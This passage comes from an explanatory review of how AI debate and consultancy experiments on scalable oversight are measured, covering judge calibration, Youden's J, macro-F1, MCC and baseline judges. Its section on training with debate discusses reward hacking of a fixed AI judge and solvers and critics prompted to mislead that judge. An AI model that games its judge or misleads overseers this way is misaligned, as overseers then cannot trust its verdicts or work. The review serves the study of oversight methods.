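By contrast, Khan and colleagues found that their human judges were underconfident in debate. The difference may come partly from the 95% limit on stated confidence, since a judge who was always right at that level would still appear 5 points underconfident. Khan and colleagues also selected their judges, training 30 people and keeping the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best. These judges then practised for several weeks before the final test.

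Khan and colleagues report that judges were better calibrated in debate than in consultancy, citing lower Brier scores. A lower Brier score doesn't establish this, because the score also depends on accuracy, and debate judges were more accurate (88% compared with 78%). If judges in each protocol had always stated their group's accuracy as their confidence, both groups would have been perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores would have been about 0.11 for debate and 0.17 for consultancy (our arithmetic). The calibration curves that Khan and colleagues also plotted are more direct evidence.

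A judge's confidence is useful to someone who can leave some questions unanswered. A hospital, for example, might accept only the verdicts that the judge is sure of and send the rest to a specialist. To test this, researchers rank the verdicts by confidence, discard the least confident first, and recalculate accuracy on the remainder as they go. The share of verdicts that remains is called the coverage, and a plot of accuracy against coverage shows how much accuracy a user gains by discarding the less confident verdicts.

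Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts below 75% confidence in debates where the human judge read a finished transcript without asking questions. This left 65% of the verdicts, and 94% of those were correct. In 100 such debates, judges would make about 12 mistakes, with only about 4 among the 65 remaining verdicts. The user would need another way to answer the other 35 questions, although the judges had answered about 27 of them correctly (our arithmetic). The discarded verdicts were therefore right about 77% of the time, even though the judges had stated less than 75% confidence in each, which is further evidence of underconfidence.

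At every confidence threshold, the verdicts that met it were more accurate in debate than in consultancy, so debate's advantage was not limited to the low-confidence verdicts that a careful user would ignore.

An accuracy-against-coverage curve depends only on the order of the judge's confidences. Raising confidences that range from 55% to 95% so that they range from 90% to 99%, in the same order, would not change the curve but could make the ECE much worse. The curve is enough for a user who has past debates with known answers, because they can find the confidence threshold that gives the required accuracy. A user without such data has to take the judge's stated confidence at face value, so calibration matters.

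Khan and colleagues also pooled the verdicts of several judges on the same question. The most successful method added up the judges' confidence in each answer and chose the answer with the larger total. With up to six judges, methods of this kind raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They did better than a simple majority vote, so the stated confidences contained information that the verdicts alone did not. But the test used only 47 questions, so a gain of ten points is fewer than five questions (our arithmetic).

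### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in both reading experiments had no views about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with judges who held strong opinions. The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

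The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the debaters and the consultant, and it could cite both reliable and misleading websites. The judges could not read these sources themselves. They questioned the AI over three rounds. Before and after each session, they said whether the claim was true and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. There were 448 sessions of each protocol.

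| Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

The paper doesn't give its formula for the Brier score, but the reported numbers fit the one-sided version, in which always answering 50% scores 0.25. In the two-sided version, 0.335 would be a good score, and judges who were right 60% of the time and markedly overconfident are very unlikely to have achieved it.

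Both groups of judgments therefore started with slightly worse scores than a constant answer of 50% would get. Debate made them slightly better than that baseline, and consultancy made them much worse. A judge who was right 70.1% of the time would score 0.231 by always reporting 85% confidence, and one who was right 60% of the time would score 0.335 by always reporting 91% (our arithmetic).

We can estimate how much of each change came from accuracy by calculating the Brier scores judges would have received if they had always stated their group's accuracy as their confidence. In debate, that score would have improved from 0.233 to 0.210, a little more than half of the actual improvement of 0.041. In consultancy, it would have worsened by only 0.003, while the actual score worsened by 0.069 (our arithmetic). Consultancy mainly made judges' confidence less trustworthy and seems to have done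 little harm to their accuracy.

The changes in confidence fit this explanation. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a session, confidence rose by an average of 20 points after consultancy and 10 points after debate. Among skeptics who were right both times, it rose by 16.7 points after debate and 10.4 points after consultancy. But judges were still overconfident under both protocols, especially when their confidence was above 80%.

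From the paper's breakdown of the sessions, we calculate that judges in consultancy sided with honest consultants 84% of the time and with dishonest ones 63% of the time. Consultancy harmed mainstream judges most. Their accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy, and they abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. Skeptics became more accurate under both protocols. Their accuracy was 4.7 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

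The order of the sessions weakens the comparison. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Accuracy and Brier scores before the sessions were nearly the same for both protocols, so the selected judges don't seem to have known more about the claims, though they may have been better at weighing arguments.

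The confidence scale is also hard to interpret because some judges stated less than 50% confidence in the answer they had just chosen, which makes no sense as a probability when there are only two possible answers. From the published rates at which judges changed their minds, we estimate that opening answers with at most 40% confidence were right about 57% of the time in debate and 49% in consultancy. These judges apparently used low numbers to mean that they were guessing.

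If the researchers scored these numbers as stated, the Brier score treated "20% confident" as a claim that the chosen answer was probably wrong. A judge who reports 20% when guessing and is right half of the time scores 0.34, while reporting 50% would score a better 0.25 (our arithmetic). The scale may therefore explain part of the poor scores before the sessions. It may also explain part of the improvement after debate, if judges used low numbers less often by the end. Khan and colleagues' study avoids this problem by setting a 55% minimum.

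The paper also reports truth-aligned confidence, which weights confidence by whether the answer was correct. It rose by about 15 points after debate for both groups of judges. After consultancy, it rose by 6.9 points for skeptics and fell by 12.6 points for mainstream judges. Like other linear scores, it rewards exaggerated confidence, so it is less informative than the Brier score.

The NeurIPS 2025 version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change. It reports that debate led in accuracy by 4% to 10% across the two topics and again finds better calibration with debate. The lead on COVID-19 claims was about 10 points, so the lead on climate claims was presumably smaller.

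### Confidence in AI judges

Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge the transcripts that their human judges had read, and measured its confidence from its token probabilities. The model was overconfident in every protocol, whereas the human judges had been underconfident in debate. Its accuracy was higher in debate than in consultancy whatever share of its least confident verdicts was discarded. In consultancy, even its most confident verdicts were not very accurate, so raising the confidence threshold would not have given a user reliable answers.

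Some of this overconfidence came from the model's tendency to favor answers in certain positions. Khan and colleagues report that in 25% of cases, swapping the two answers reversed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict but left its confidence above 98%, so it must have assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer in one of the two orders. If a model gives an answer 98% in one order and 2% in the other, averaging the two gives 50%, which is a much better measure of how well it can tell the answers apart. Researchers who already judge each debate in both orders can make this correction without running the judge again.

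GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, but the results cited in *Binary Agreement* suggest that newer models still give poor confidence estimates.

Giving an AI judge a human background can make it more accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the researchers told GPT-4o to judge as a person with the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of a study participant. These judges were right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters also knew the background and 77.3% when they didn't, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a background. However, they agreed with the human judges in only about two-thirds of debates, so they may not be unsure about the same debates as the people they imitate.

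Recent experiments on code raise a further problem with measuring a judge's calibration only on questions with one correct and one incorrect answer. Elasky and Nakasako had two copies of GPT-5 each propose a solution to the same programming problem, so both could be wrong. When both were wrong, the judge reached the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Debate changed 21% of verdicts relative to a judge who saw no arguments, while consultancy changed only 4.6%.

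These figures concern verdicts, not stated confidence, but they show how calibration could break down. In an experiment with assigned sides, the judge can assume that one debater is right. Suppose a judge always reports 80% confidence and is right in 80% of such debates, which gives an ECE of zero. If both debaters are wrong in a fifth of later debates, and the judge still always endorses one debater with 80% confidence, accuracy falls to 64% and the ECE rises to 0.16 (our arithmetic).

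## Measures for experiments in which the AI chooses its own side

When an AI chooses which answer to defend, the experimenter no longer controls how often it defends the correct one. Judge accuracy then depends on both the AI's skill at the task and the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Let *q* be the probability that the AI's answer is correct. In open consultancy, the judge is right when accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one, so

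judge accuracy = *qh* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*).

A judge who always agrees with the AI has *h* = *d* = 1 and scores *q*, as in the OpenTrust example. A careful judge can score lower. For example, a judge who accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones is right 80% of the time, whatever *q* is. If the AI is right 90% of the time, this judge would be more accurate if they accepted every answer.

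### Separating the judge from the AI

To get around this, researchers treat the judge as a classifier that labels each answer correct or incorrect, and count four kinds of verdict:

- true positives (TP), correct answers that the judge accepts
- false positives (FP), wrong answers that the judge accepts
- true negatives (TN), wrong answers that the judge rejects
- false negatives (FN), correct answers that the judge rejects

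The false positive rate is FP/(FP + TN), the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, which is the same quantity as *d*. On its own it is easy to minimize, since a judge who rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero. Youden's *J*, the difference *h* − *d* introduced earlier, takes account of correct answers too. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for any judge whose verdicts don't depend on whether the answer is correct. With assigned sides, *q* is ½ and the accuracy formula reduces to ½ + ½(*h* − *d*), or (1 + *J*)/2, so

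*J* = 2 × accuracy − 1.

An accuracy of 80% with assigned sides therefore always means a *J* of 0.6. When the AI chooses its side, 80% could also mean a *J* of zero, if the AI is right 80% of the time and the judge always agrees. Some researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracies on correct and wrong answers. It equals (1 + *J*)/2 for every value of *q*, so it contains the same information as *J*.

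Macro-F1 combines two scores, one for each kind of answer. The F1 score for correct answers is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that the judge accepts). The F1 score for wrong answers does the same for rejections. In terms of the four counts,

F1 for correct answers = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for wrong answers = 2TN/(2TN + FP + FN)

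and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

MCC and *J* have a simple relationship. Let *m* be the share of all answers that the judge accepts. The covariance between verdict and truth is *q*(1 − *q*)(*h* − *d*), and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

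MCC = *J* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/(*m*(1 − *m*))).

The two are equal when the judge accepts exactly as many answers as are correct. The table compares the measures for some invented judges.

| Judge | *q* | *h* | *d* | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 0.38 | undefined | 0 |
| Accepts 80% at random | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 56% | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
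| Careful judge | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.6 |
| Accepts everything | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.47 | undefined | 0 |
| Careful judge | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.6 |

When the AI is right 90% of the time, accuracy ranks the careful judge below the one who accepts everything. Macro-F1 ranks them correctly, but the careful judge scores lower on both macro-F1 and MCC than at *q* = 0.6, despite behaving the same way. The random judge also gets a higher macro-F1 score by rejecting a few answers without looking at them.

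Elasky and colleagues use the always-agree case to explain why they don't rely on accuracy. In one of their consultancy experiments, the consultant was right 60.8% of the time, so a judge that always agreed would be 60.8% accurate. Its F1 score would be 2 × 0.608/1.608 = 0.756 for correct answers and zero for wrong ones, because it never rejects anything. Macro-F1, the average of the two scores, would be 0.378, and *J* would be zero. They describe their actual judge as always agreeing, but by their paper's error counts it rejected about 30% of the wrong solutions and 4% of the correct ones. Those rates give a macro-F1 of 0.62 and a *J* of 0.26 (our arithmetic), so the always-agree case is better read as a hypothetical.

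Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for choosing AI judges in general by their balanced accuracy. They object to accuracy, precision and F1 because all three change with the mix of right and wrong cases.

*J* is also useful when the judge's verdict serves as a reward. The judge accepts a share *d* + *qJ* of all answers. If *h* and *d* stay the same, an AI that becomes ten percentage points more accurate therefore raises its acceptance rate by 10*J* percentage points. If *J* is zero, becoming more accurate doesn't raise the rate.

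Someone who needs an answer may care more about the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which *J* doesn't measure. For the careful judge, that share is 14% when *q* is 0.6 and 3% when *q* is 0.9.

### Nine tasks with assigned and chosen sides

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate and consultancy, both when the AI was assigned a side and when it chose its own. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and reduced every question to two answers. Three datasets were reading tasks in which the judge could not see the source text, which was a QuALITY story, a short Wikipedia article, or an expert's explanation of the answer to a graduate-level science question. Five had no hidden text. Four of these tested general knowledge, grade-school mathematics, logic and common misconceptions, and the fifth used the same science questions without the explanations. The ninth dataset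 had college-level questions with images.

The debaters and consultants were all Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also served as a judge, alongside the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, but only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the image questions. All of these models are now several generations old.

With assigned sides, debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all three types of task, but it did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. On the reading tasks, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, though judges did best when they could read the text themselves. On the tasks without hidden text, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, while Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more accurate without it. On the image questions, debate made no significant difference.

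Changing the format had little effect. Judges were about as accurate after one turn as after three, and having debaters pick the most persuasive of four draft arguments didn't help. Asking judges to reason in writing before deciding either made no significant difference or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges replaced the debaters' better reasoning with their own.

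For the open protocols, Kenton and colleagues reused the existing transcripts. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly and treated its answer as its choice. They kept only the consultancies in which it had defended that answer, and in the debates they labeled the debater defending it the protagonist. The AI's choice was correct for 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the questions without hidden text and 71% of the image questions.

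Open debate in this study therefore uses the same debates and verdicts as assigned debate, so its overall accuracy should be nearly the same. Consultancy changes much more, because the share of consultants defending a wrong answer falls from 50% to between 12% and 29%.

On every type of task, judges sided with the AI's choice at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate. They were also more accurate in open consultancy on the reading tasks. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate under both protocols, while weaker judges were less accurate in open debate.

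Kenton and colleagues also split the verdicts by whether the AI had chosen correctly, which made debate look better. In open consultancy, judges were equally convinced by right and wrong choices, so *J* was about zero. In open debate, judges were somewhat less likely to accept a correct choice but much more likely to reject a wrong one.

A judge can have high accuracy and a *J* of zero. If a judge accepted 90% of right choices and 90% of wrong ones, accuracy on the reading tasks would still be 80%. When 88% of choices are correct, a protocol that lowers *h* by one percentage point must lower *d* by 7.3 points to keep accuracy the same (our arithmetic). Kenton and colleagues argue that catching wrong choices probably matters most for oversight.

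The evidence about wrong choices comes from roughly 46 reading questions, 102 questions without hidden text and 37 image questions (our arithmetic), a fairly small part of the data. *J* can change when the AI chooses its side. Judges caught fewer wrong answers when the consultant had chosen them than when the experimenter had assigned them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions an AI gets wrong by itself are harder than average. If so, a *J* measured with assigned sides will overstate how well the judge can catch the AI's own mistakes.

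#### Debater strength and judge accuracy

In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested whether more persuasive debaters lead to better verdicts. They sampled 512 one-turn debates between five debaters, ranging from Gemma 7B to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that picked the best of four arguments, and calculated Elo ratings from the results. Every debater did better when defending the correct answer. On the reading tasks, higher-rated debaters led to more accurate verdicts. On the tasks without hidden text, both ratings and judge accuracy varied less between debaters.

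Kenton and colleagues call the overall effect relatively small. Picking the best of four arguments seemed to raise a debater's rating without significantly improving accuracy. The ratings may also partly reflect the judges' tastes, because Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest. Kenton and colleagues speculate that models prefer text from their own model family.

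A small error analysis suggests why better arguments didn't help more. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge was wrong. Eleven of the 12 failures on logic questions came from the judge's reasoning errors, and the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. In six of the 12 failures on questions about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous.

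### A critic that may agree

In open debate, one debater chooses an answer and the other has to oppose it. Elasky and colleagues instead let the critic decide whether to agree with the proposer's solution. The two then argue for two rounds before a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

Elasky and colleagues used 976 competitive programming problems, with solutions checked by hidden tests, and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples and produce the exact output grid. Their main measure was macro-F1.

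The table gives their macro-F1 scores and the values of *h*, *d* and *J* that we calculated from their error counts. Each cell shows consultancy first and debate second. Our values for the coding pairings are approximate because the two protocols covered slightly different sets of problems.

| Debater and judge | Task | *h* | *d* | *J* | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.49, 0.22 | 0.50, 0.78 | 0.766, 0.906 |
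| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.96, 0.99 | 0.70, 0.47 | 0.26, 0.52 | 0.615, 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.61, 0.33 | 0.35, 0.62 | 0.692, 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.93, 0.95 | 0.42, 0.42 | 0.52, 0.53 | 0.777, 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.84, 0.88 | 0.38, 0.43 | 0.46, 0.46 | 0.741, 0.739 |

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and had no significant effect in the other two. With a simpler judge prompt, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14, so Elasky and colleagues give the overall range as 7 to 16 points.

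In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted far fewer wrong solutions after debate. Elasky and colleagues calculated the drop of 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points mentioned earlier as a share of all verdicts, including those on correct solutions. By our calculation, the drop is 23 to 28 points as a share of wrong solutions only. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 to 10.9 points.

The false positive rate alone would give a misleading picture of the Claude pairing. When Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, it accepted 65% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. When it also saw the critic's opening argument, it accepted 99% of correct solutions and 49% of wrong ones. The critic made false positives more common but doubled *J* from 0.25 to 0.50 (our arithmetic), mainly by persuading an overly skeptical judge to accept correct solutions.

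#### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate works if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the pairings that improved, the judges' macro-F1 after debate was within three points of the critic's. The critic had no advantage over the judge in the other two pairings.

Elasky and colleagues' analysis of the transcripts supports the second condition. They asked an AI model to review correct verdicts for signs that the judge had itself checked the solution. The model found such checking in 78–100% of these verdicts in the three pairings that improved. For gpt-oss, the share fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Nobody compared these labels with human ones, but labeling errors alone are unlikely to explain a difference this large. With only five pairings, the explanation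 is still a hypothesis, as they acknowledge.

The size of the benefit also depends on how good the judge is without help. Elasky and colleagues reran the larger Qwen pairing with a stronger judge and with the simpler prompt.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy macro-F1 | Debate macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 |
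| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 |

Debate scores barely changed, while consultancy scores rose by up to 13 points. With the stronger judge and simpler prompt, the remaining 1.9-point gap was not significant. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and do its own checks, which seems to have led the smaller judge to reject correct solutions. Part of debate's original 14-point lead was therefore due to a prompt that lowered consultancy scores.

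Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the solution and that message reached the same verdict as after a full debate. Extra text alone doesn't explain the benefit, because adding a second consultant with its own solution did not produce a similar gain on the coding problems.

#### Errors in the answer key

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can make the measured false positive rate badly wrong. In an earlier experiment on a different coding benchmark, BigCodeBench, Elasky and Nakasako found a false positive rate of 90% in debate and 30% when the judge saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues later had AI models review the benchmark, and the models flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks.

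One task was to produce a series of dates that included both the first and last day. January 1 to January 10 should therefore give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote solutions that gave ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. Elasky and colleagues now attribute the 90% rate to test errors like this rather than to debate, and they used other benchmarks for their main results.

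### The June 2026 update and the dispute over macro-F1

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added three pairings on competition mathematics, bringing the total to eight. Debate improved macro-F1 in five of the eight, including two of the new ones. The larger Qwen models gained 15.5 points and the gpt-oss models gained 6.4.

In mathematics, however, much of debate's lead over consultancy arose because consultancy lowered judges' scores. Elasky and colleagues found that judges were much more likely to agree with a wrong solution when a consultant defended it. Compared with showing judges only the solution, a full debate helped only with the larger Qwen models, where it raised the score from 0.641 to 0.690. The score fell from 0.750 to 0.746 with gpt-oss and from 0.625 to 0.575 with the smaller Qwen models.

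The update also weakens the claim that successful judges check the critic's arguments. Judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, and Elasky and colleagues now think the judges were probably mostly accepting the critic's view without checking it, even though they had been prompted to verify the solution themselves.

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to macro-F1 as a measure. A judge who guesses at random, but accepts 50% of answers in debate and 90% in consultancy, will have a higher macro-F1 in debate despite learning nothing from either. The commenter put the two scores at 0.5 and 0.18. If half the answers are correct, we get 0.50 and 0.40, a smaller gap that still supports the objection.

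Elasky and colleagues acknowledged that macro-F1 depends on how often the judge says yes, and responded with two checks. They first calculated how random judges with the same acceptance rates as the real ones would score. For the larger Qwen models on code, the real judge accepted 79.0% of solutions in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Random judges with those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, so the difference in acceptance rates would account for only about one point of the 14-point gap.

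They also recalculated the results with Youden's *J*, which is zero for any random judge. Debate's advantage was significant in all five pairings in which macro-F1 had improved. This reply is more convincing than the random-judge calculation, which covers only one pairing and corrects only the score that a judge would get by chance.

In the new figures, the size of debate's lead also depends heavily on the measure. For the larger Qwen models on mathematics, the lead is 15.5 points on macro-F1, 12.6 on *J* (twice the published 6.3-point gain in balanced accuracy) and 2.5 on plain accuracy. A reader who saw only macro-F1 might greatly overestimate how many more verdicts were right under debate.

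### Following the judge through training

The AI's accuracy changes during training, so the judge's accuracy can rise or fall even if the judge is no better or worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) in their 2026 experiment on training with debate, and defined reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC as training continues. They preferred MCC to accuracy because it uses all four kinds of verdict and depends less on the share of solutions that are correct.

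Kenton and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both solver and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. Besides the runs with and without a critic, they trained a model directly on the answer key.

Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily as the solver's reward rose and its accuracy declined. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer, the reward rose less and accuracy stayed near its peak. The researchers took these measurements on problems held out from training.

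Rising reward and falling accuracy already put a limit on how well the judge can be doing. Leaving aside penalties for format, the solver's average reward *r* is the share of its solutions that the judge accepts:

*r* = *qh* + (1 − *q*)*d*.

Since *h* can't exceed 1, *d* must be at least (*r* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). If the average reward were 0.95 and only 65% of solutions were correct, the judge would have to accept at least 86% of the wrong ones (our arithmetic). Researchers need an answer key to calculate this minimum, because it depends on *q*.

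MCC also depends on *q*, but the changes in the solver's accuracy are unlikely to explain a steady fall. If a judge always accepted 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, MCC would fall only from 0.53 to 0.52 as the solver's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%. A bigger concern is that MCC can overrate a judge that accepts almost everything. If 70% of solutions are correct and the judge accepts all of these and 90% of the wrong ones, *J* is only 0.10 but MCC is 0.27, because the few solutions the judge rejects are all wrong (our arithmetic). In training, *J* would show more directly how little the solver gains by being correct.

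The accuracy results are less certain than they look. The peak of 74.7% with a critic combines four runs with different prompts or word limits, and the 72.6% without one combines three. The run trained on the answer key reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also had to use the answer key to find the peaks. Developers without one wouldn't know when to stop training, so Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that debate kept accuracy near its peak.

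Debate took longer to reach that peak. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

#### Weaker judges and misleading critics

In another test, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to under 50 words. MCC fell fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the solver could also reply to the critic. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. Early experiments with the normal judge had found no benefit from letting the solver reply.

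When the solver could reply, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's in ordinary debate but fell at about the same rate, and the solver became nearly as accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast MCC falls may matter more than its level, although a low MCC slows learning. A judge with a modest but stable *J* or MCC might therefore be more useful in training than one whose score starts higher but falls quickly.

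The judge's MCC and the solver's accuracy don't always rise and fall together. Kenton and colleagues used the weakened judge to repeat their test of prompting the solver to give wrong answers, and this time they also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The judge's verdicts were less reliable than in ordinary debate, but the solver's accuracy still peaked at roughly the same level.

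## Blind judges, fully informed judges and prior beliefs as reference points

Whether 76% accuracy after a debate is a good result depends on how well the judge would have done without it. If the judge could have scored 75% by guessing from the question, the debate added almost nothing. If the judge would have scored 50% alone, and people with all the evidence score only 80%, the debate produced most of the improvement that was possible.

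Researchers therefore test judges under other conditions. A blind judge sees the question and the candidate answers but not the arguments or the source text. A full-information judge reads the same source text as the debaters. Some experimenters also ask each judge for an answer before the debate and compare it with the judge's answer afterwards.

### What a blind judge shows

A blind judge may score above chance because the judge already knows the answer or because the question reveals it. Either would raise accuracy under every protocol, and a reader might wrongly attribute the increase to the debate.

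Khan and colleagues had a particular reason to check for prior knowledge, because their stories came from Project Gutenberg, a public online library, and a language model could have read them in training. Their AI judge was right 48% of the time when blind, so it apparently didn't remember the stories and couldn't guess the answers. This result holds only for the models they tested, so a newer judge would need its own blind test on these questions.

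When only the debaters can see the text, beating a blind judge is a weak test, because almost any true information from the text helps. Even consultants, who defended the wrong answer half of the time, raised accuracy from 48% to 54% with AI judges and from 60% to 78% with human judges. Beating a blind judge therefore shows that the judge learned something about the text, but not that hearing opposing sides helped. Irving and colleagues used a stricter comparison in 2018, when they showed their image classifier six random pixels. The equivalent here would be a judge who reads a few random passages from the story.

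The same comparison is much more demanding when everybody can see the problem, because a judge who lacks only the arguments can try to solve it alone. Debate has to correct the judge's mistakes without leading the judge to abandon correct answers.

Khan and colleagues tried debates of this kind before they settled on hidden stories. GPT-4 argued both sides and judged the debates on ten public benchmarks. Debate did worse than a single model on nine of them, and better only on a test of common misconceptions. The comparison was especially strict because the single model's score was the best of several prompting methods. Khan and colleagues then tried graduate-level science questions, on which GPT-4 alone scored below 40%, but found that the debaters didn't know enough to make a persuasive case. Using a weaker judge, Claude 2, with GPT-4 debaters didn't help either.

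These were preliminary tests with models from 2023, and the paper describes them only briefly. But Kenton and colleagues' larger 2024 study also found no consistent gain over an unaided judge when no text was hidden from the judge. A gain of a few points over an unaided judge may therefore be better evidence for debate than a much larger gain over a blind judge.

### What a full-information judge shows

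A fully informed judge's accuracy shows how well the judge could do if the debaters passed on everything relevant. It may still fall short of 100% because the judge misreads the text or the answer key is wrong. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the AI judge was right 92.5% of the time when given the whole story.

The accuracy of judges who read the full story is only an approximate ceiling. Debaters might point out a passage that a reader would have missed, so a judge could do better after a debate than after only reading the story. If everyone already sees the whole problem, there is no hidden text to reveal, and researchers need a different ceiling, such as the accuracy of a stronger model.

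Khan and colleagues used the 89% accuracy that Pang and colleagues' readers achieved on the hard questions with unlimited time as their figure for fully informed human judges, whom they didn't test themselves. They called it a lower bound because they had kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, and they expected people to do better than 89% on these.

Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 92.5% for their experiment, which happens to match the AI judge's score. The debaters' ratings of the answer key imply a ceiling of about 92% by our arithmetic, since a judge who agreed with the debaters would miss about half of the 10% of questions they found ambiguous and all of the 3% where they leaned towards the other answer.

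### Gap recovered

To combine the two reference points, researchers calculate how much of the distance between them a protocol covers:

gap recovered = (protocol accuracy − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

A protocol that does no better than the floor recovers 0% of the gap, and one that reaches the ceiling recovers 100%. Khan and colleagues took the measure from a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues about training strong models with weaker supervisors. For debate with their AI judges, the result is (76 − 48)/(92.5 − 48), or about 63%. The table gives this and other versions, all of which we calculated ourselves.

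| Judges | Floor | Ceiling | Gap recovered by debate | Gap recovered by consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Khan and colleagues | 48% | 92.5% | 63% | 13% |
| Human, Khan and colleagues | 60% | 89% | 97% | 62% |
| Human, Khan and colleagues | 60% | 100% | 70% | 45% |
| Human, Michael and colleagues | 50% | 92.5% | 80% | 56% |

The 50% floor in the last row is an assumption, made because those judges nearly always gave opening probabilities close to 50%.

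In Khan and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by 28 points over the blind judge for both AI and human judges. This gain closed 63% of the gap between blind and fully informed judges for AI and 97% for humans, only because the gap is smaller for humans. If the human ceiling is set at 100% instead of the fully informed judges' 89%, the same debates close 70% of the gap.

Other results in the paper suggest that the true ceiling is well above 89%. Pooled verdicts reached 95% to 98% accuracy in debate, so most of these questions have answers that people can identify. The researchers also read every debate that ended in a wrong verdict and found that the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotes in 67% of them. Since 12% of verdicts were wrong, better quotes might have prevented errors in up to 8% of debates (our arithmetic), whereas a ceiling of 89% would allow an improvement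 of only one percentage point.

#### Whether the figures share a test set

The calculation assumes that the scores for the protocol, the floor and the ceiling were measured on equally difficult questions. For Khan and colleagues' human judges, the three scores come from different sets of questions. The debates and consultancies covered the same 47 questions. The floor comes from 480 blind judgments on 24 other questions, because a person who has already answered a question can't answer it afresh. The 89% ceiling comes from Pang and colleagues' whole set of hard questions, on which readers chose among four answers instead of two.

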